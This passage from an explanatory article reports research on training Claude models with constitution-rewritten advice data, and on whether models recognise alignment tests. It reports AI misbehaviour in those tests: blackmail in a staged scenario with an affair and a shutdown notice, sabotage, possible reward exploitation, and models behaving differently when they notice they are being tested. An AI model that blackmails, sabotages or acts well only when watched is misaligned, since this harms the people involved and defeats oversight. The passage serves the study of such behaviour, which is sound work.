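The researchers conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it only the action. One of their experiments supports this well. As the last step in making the advice data, they had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases, almost as often as without the training. The quality of the training responses therefore mattered a great deal, even though the training conversations looked nothing like the tests.

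The evidence that the reasoning in the advice data caused the better audit results is weaker, because that data also covered different situations from the test-like data, and either difference could have helped the model behave well elsewhere. The researchers did find that variety helps. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to simple training conversations led to faster improvement on the tests, even though the model never needed the tools. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither was written for that test.

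Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations that neither the tests nor the audit cover.

### Recognising a test

A good result on such a test is also less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, as models sometimes can. The test may be in the model's training data, or the situation may look staged, for example when a secret affair and a shutdown notice appear in the same batch of emails. A model that behaves well only when it notices such signs would resemble the English hospitals that brought in extra staff for the weeks when officials measured waiting times.

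Kutasov and colleagues addressed the first possibility by using models whose initial training on text ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test. The second is harder to exclude. They think Claude Sonnet 4 treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in fiction might. When they gave the AI in the sabotage test a name other than Claude, it misbehaved considerably more often. If a name can have that effect, signs that a situation is staged could also make a model misbehave more or less often.

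Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses cases where the model detects the test and doesn't mention it. They can check more directly by running the same situation with and without the details that suggest a test and comparing what the model does.
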